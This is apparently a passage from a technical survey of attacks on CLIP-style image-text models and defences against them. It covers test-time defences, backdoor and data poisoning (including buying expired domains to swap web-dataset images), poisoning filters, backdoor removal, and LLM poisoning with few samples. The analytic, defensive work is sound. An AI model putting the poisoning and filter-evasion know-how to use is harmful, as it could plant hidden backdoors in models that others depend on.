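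The paper's test of how many descriptions to use gives further reason for caution. Averaged over four datasets, robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description, 45.4% with four, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. Five of the ten settings did worse than TGA-ZSR's 47.1% on the same datasets. If a variety of descriptions were the main cause of the gain, accuracy should not rise and fall this erratically as the number changes. The evidence from full captions in QT-AFT is more convincing.

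#### Tuned prompts

Adversarial prompt tuning trains prompt vectors, as CoOp does, on labelled images with adversarial perturbations. Both encoders stay fixed, so a perturbation still moves the image's embedding as far as before, but the tuned class vectors can depend less on the directions in which it moves. This requires far less training than changing the encoder. However, it needs labelled examples, and the prompt may overfit to its training classes, as with any learned prompt.

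R-TPT tunes the prompt for each test image without labels. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, its accuracy averaged 63.3% on ordinary images and 51.2% on images attacked with PGD at 1/255, compared with about 1% for the original CLIP under the same attack. It took 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.4 for CLIP alone. The way researchers test such defences casts serious doubt on the 51.2% figure, as discussed below.

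#### Misspelt prompts

Small changes to a prompt can also alter the output. A misspelling can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which changes its vector. In the earlier invented example, "van" has the vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), and a photo of a van has a similarity of 0.49 to "van" and 0.41 to "car". Suppose a typing error changes the vector for "van" to (0.36, 0.48, 0.80). The photo's similarity to the misspelt word is then only 0.30, so the program labels the photo a car.

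A changed label affects every image the program compares with it, not just one classification as a perturbed image does. Most operators can prevent label tampering by checking a fixed label list once. This isn't possible when the text comes from strangers, as in a search engine or a filter that compares pictures with their captions.

The adversarial training methods described so far don't protect against altered text, because they change only the image encoder. Naghavian and Tavassolipour acknowledge this limitation of their method and say that future work should cover the text encoder. LEAF, a 2025 method, trains the text encoder to keep the embedding of a slightly altered text close to that of the original, much as FARE does for images. An attacker who can change both inputs could still combine the two kinds of attack, so a system that accepts text and images from strangers needs protection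 for both encoders.

### Defences applied at test time

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so several groups try to repair each image just before CLIP classifies it. Test-time counterattack (TTC), from 2025, adds a second small perturbation that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its current position, on the assumption that an attack has pushed the embedding to an unnatural place and almost anywhere else is better.

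TTC has nothing to guide its search towards the right place. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) widens the search with random sideways steps. Its method, DOC, also compares the image with noisy copies of itself to set how strongly to intervene. On 16 datasets, DOC had 31.0% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with TTC's 21.2%, and 58.3% accuracy on ordinary images.

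CSR, the method from Nie and colleagues, uses a blurred copy of the image as its guide. Since attacks rely mostly on fine detail, blurring removes much of the perturbation. CSR works in three steps:

1. It embeds the image and the blurred copy. If their similarity is at least 0.85, it treats the image as ordinary and leaves it alone.
2. Otherwise, it adjusts the image over three rounds, moving the embedding towards the blurred copy's and away from the suspicious one.
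3. It passes CLIP the version that best meets both aims.

Across 16 datasets, CSR scored 62.9% on ordinary images, less than a percentage point below the original CLIP, and 58.1% under PGD at 1/255. The check adds less than a millisecond per ordinary image, and a repair takes about 23 milliseconds. CSR fails against attacks that don't depend on fine detail. When Nie and colleagues shifted colours across the whole image, CSR's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%.

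#### Whether the attacker knows the defence

These results look far better than those of adversarial training, but they answer an easier question. Write D for the repair step. The defended system classifies D(x + δ), so an attacker who knows the defence would look for

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(D(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The standard attacks in such tests usually maximise $\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)$ instead, without accounting for D. The main results for DOC and CSR come from standard attacks rather than attacks adapted to the defence.

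The CSR results show that the attacks fell short of the worst case. On aircraft, the defended model scored 22.7% on ordinary images and 31.2% on attacked ones. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbed images carry information about the boundary between classes. This is plausible because the attack uses the correct label to push the image away from its class, so reversing the push can lead CLIP to a correct answer it would have missed on the ordinary image. An attacker who knew about CSR would have no reason to leave that information in the image.

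In the same comparison, AutoAttack at 4/255 also had little effect on FARE, whose accuracy on general objects fell from 66.6% to 65.4%. Waseda and colleagues attacked FARE at the same limit and measured an average fall from 50.3% to 22.4% on their datasets. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Nie and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original CLIP and then gave the same images to every defence.

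Results for the same defence can also differ widely between papers. Jiang and colleagues measured about 22% for TTC under AutoAttack at 4/255, while Nie and colleagues found less than 1% on each of four groups of datasets. The papers differ in several settings, so it is hard to tell which setting caused the gap.

Jiang and colleagues themselves write that test-time defences "remain susceptible to attacks designed to circumvent their mechanisms". Both groups have published their code, so an operator can't rely on the defence being secret.

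Adversarial training is easier to test fairly because the defence is part of the encoder's weights, so an ordinary attack on the encoder already takes it into account. Even then, a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Xing and colleagues measured TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy at 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, whereas the original paper had reported 31.6% under AutoAttack with different training data. Any single attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger one may exist. AdvFLYP's limit of 37.7% comes from a strong attack on the defended model, while CSR's 58.1% comes from a weaker attack that probably ignored the defence, so the higher figure is not evidence that CSR is safer.

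## Tampering with the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds image-caption pairs to the training set that teach the model to make mistakes. Stickers and altered pixels, by contrast, mislead a model that has already been trained. Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misclassify one picture that the attacker chose. A backdoor makes it assign a chosen class to any picture containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

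### Why a few bad pairs can matter

CLIP learns well despite many wrong captions because the errors are inconsistent. For example, one dog photo might have a caption about a wedding and another a caption about a car. Poisoned pairs all repeat the same false connection, so CLIP can learn it.

Repetition matters because the ideal score in contrastive training rises when a pattern and a phrase occur together more often than by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 3 million images contain a trigger, that all 300 have captions about bananas, and that 0.1% of all captions mention bananas. The ratio is

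$$\frac{p(\text{trigger},\text{banana})}{p(\text{trigger})\,p(\text{banana})}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0001\times 0.001}=1{,}000$$

With randomly mismatched captions, the ratio would be about 1. Adding ten times as much clean data leaves the ratio at 1,000, because the two probabilities that involve the trigger shrink together. A larger dataset can still protect the model if the model never learns such a rare pattern during training, but an ideally trained model would learn it.

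Hardly anyone reviews web captions, and an attacker can use one to link a pattern in an image to any phrase. The poisoned data can therefore harm a classifier built years later, with classes nobody had defined at the time of the attack.

An attacker has less control with false captions than with false labels in a conventional dataset. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out that a false caption influences the image's embedding but doesn't determine it, because training could instead move the caption's embedding and leave the image's unchanged.

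### How few pairs it took

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million web images with captions. With three poisoned pairs, the model put a chosen picture into a chosen ImageNet class in 40% of attempts. When they trained on 15 million Flickr photos, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoors required more poisoned pairs. With 300 among the 3 million (0.01%), they worked about half the time. Earlier backdoor attacks on conventional classifiers had typically required poisoning about 1% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly in any of the CLIP models.

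The number of poisoned pairs needed depends on the training setup. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) used the same dataset with smaller batches and about twice as many passes through the data. Their backdoor worked on 95.3% of test images with only 75 poisoned pairs, and on 99.9% with 1,500.

A backdoor may also arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 near-identical birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They searched two trained models, one of them a public OpenCLIP release, for a pattern that would make the model match images to that caption. The patterns they found worked on 92% and 99% of ImageNet photos. A search like this can also find an ordinary adversarial pattern, so the high rates alone don't prove that the repeated pictures created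 a backdoor.

### Poisoning a web-scale dataset

These experiments assumed that an attacker could get bad pairs into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether that was realistic. Large image-text datasets are usually lists of captions and web links, and each developer downloads the pictures again from those links. Some of the linked domains have expired, so an attacker could buy them and supply different pictures under the old captions. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would have cost $60.

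The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they changed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions as they were. The trained model put six of ten target pictures into the wrong class the researchers had chosen. In a second test with ten harmless pictures, about 90% set off a filter for sexual content that relies on CLIP. The samples are small and come from a single training run, but 0.01% of this dataset would be 40,000 images, 40 times the number used per target.

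Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already exploited this weakness. Of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M, about 4 million hosted at least one image that had changed since the dataset's release. The researchers found no malicious changes in the domains they examined.

#### Integrity checks

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the researchers' first draft still came without hashes.

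A hash check reliably catches a swapped picture, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who required a match would lose more than half of the available images, which helps explain why LAION's maintainers made the check optional. The check also can't detect an image-caption pair that was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it.

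### Filtering suspicious pairs

Many developers already discard pairs whose image and caption have a low CLIP similarity. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3, and DataComp, another public collection, kept the best-matching 30% of its pairs. This filtering should remove a photo of a dog captioned "banana", but a model can still learn a false connection from a pair that looks plausible. Filtering at collection also misses images that someone swaps later, as in the LAION-400M experiment, unless developers filter again after downloading.

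*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against 19 attacks on image-text models, eight of them on contrastive pre-training. One of the eight, from *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), poisons captions instead of images, a method that had received little study. Another, from *BadCLIP++* (2026), is designed to be hard to notice. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs each filter removed.

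| Attack | Similarity filter | Outlier detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch as trigger | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 93.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| *BadCLIP++* | 26.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Clean pairs removed, average over 19 attacks | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Similarity filtering removes most crudely mismatched pairs but few plausible ones. Across all 19 attacks, it removed at least 93% of the poisoned pairs in six and at most 26% in the other thirteen. But the test used a mild filter. DataComp discards 70% of all pairs, so it should remove about 70% of the poisoned pairs even if they score exactly like clean ones, and an attacker would then need roughly three times as many.

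*Better Safe than Sorry* takes a softer approach.

SafeCLIP, a method from 2023, sorts image-caption pairs by similarity early in training and treats only those with clearly high scores as safe. In one test, 0.000375% of the pairs it treated as safe were poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the whole dataset. But when Huang and colleagues tested it, SafeCLIP separated poisoned from clean pairs no better than chance for some triggers.

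#### Looking for outliers

Huang and colleagues' own detector uses the fact that a model trained on poisoned data places images with the trigger close together and far from all others. Because these images are rare, a random sample of the data contains few or none of them, so each one looks isolated. With a ResNet-50, the detector ranked a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. With a Vision Transformer, this fell to 71% in the worst case, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. After the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained a ResNet-50 model, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, and ordinary accuracy changed little.

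The same detector, listed in the table as the outlier detector, did very badly in the test by Li and colleagues. This is possibly because Huang and colleagues took their embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to filter the data before any such training.

TraceGuard looks for relationships across the whole dataset, such as a phrase that recurs under otherwise unrelated pictures. It removed 98.4% of the poison on average, but only 91.3% of the poisoned pairs in the caption attack, which still succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate control, removing every poisoned pair cut the success rate to 1.6%.

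More worryingly, TraceGuard missed the *BadCLIP++* attack at all four poison rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. An attack on a web-scale dataset would probably poison far less than 5% of the data. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 20% of the data from datasets that contained no poison.

### Cleaning a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data, but can fine-tune it on clean pairs. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning hardly helps. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a patch backdoor still worked on 99.8% of images afterward. Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the false connection.

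CleanCLIP adds a second loss, which matches each image and each text with an altered copy of itself. This makes the image encoder group images by content without help from captions. With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP cut the success rates of four backdoors from 84–99.9% to 0.1–11%. ImageNet accuracy fell by at most one point, though those models started at only about 19%. On OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, which the researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

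*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) reports triggers that survive CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP's altered copies include noise-like distortions, which may be why it removes noisy triggers well, but nothing like regular stripes or a watermark. The paper's alternative, PAR, pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, whatever the trigger, while the usual contrastive loss on clean pairs restores accuracy. The table shows the share of ImageNet photos with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

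| Image encoder and trigger | Poisoned model | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noisy patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| ResNet-50, watermark text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Vision Transformer, noisy patch | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Vision Transformer, striped patch | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Vision Transformer, faint triangles | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |

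In these tests both methods lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 to 5.5 points. PAR is better throughout, but it still leaves a backdoor that works half the time. Fine-tuning the Vision Transformer on 500,000 computer-generated pairs instead cut the striped patch's success rate to 3.7%, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Bansal and colleagues removed their backdoors almost completely by training the image encoder on 50,000 labelled photos, which requires the labels that zero-shot classification was meant to avoid.

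### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Laboratory experiments may overstate the risk of poisoning to large models, because most used a few million pairs and weak models, whereas developers now train on billions of filtered pairs. If an attack requires a fixed share of 0.01%, an attacker would need 760,000 poisoned pairs in the pool of 7.6 billion that Mistral used for Clipstral. The experiments are much less likely to overstate the risk if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share, because 1,000 pairs would be only 0.000013% of that pool.

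Most of the evidence suggests that a backdoor's strength depends more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pairs in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million, so dilution matters when there is very little poison. Bansal and colleagues found success rates of about 99% or more with 1,500 poisoned pairs, whether the dataset had 500,000 pairs or 3 million. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor than small ones.

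Language models show the same pattern over a wider range. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, however large their share of the training data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples.

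*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to show the opposite. Three backdoors in LLaVA worked when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and failed completely at 0.1%. But lowering the share of poisoned examples also lowered their number, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

It makes sense for an attack to need a constant number of poisoned pairs, whatever the size of the dataset, if clean pairs rarely contain the trigger, because they then do little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. How often the model trains on each poisoned pair may matter more. The LAION-400M model made 32 passes through its data, while Clipstral's 55 billion training pairs amount to only about seven passes through its pool. An attacker might therefore need several times as many poisoned pairs to have the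 same effect on Clipstral, and more still to get past a strict filter. That would still be thousands of pairs, far fewer than the 760,000 that a fixed share implies. This estimate for a pool of billions is an extrapolation, because the largest contrastive experiment here used 400 million pairs.
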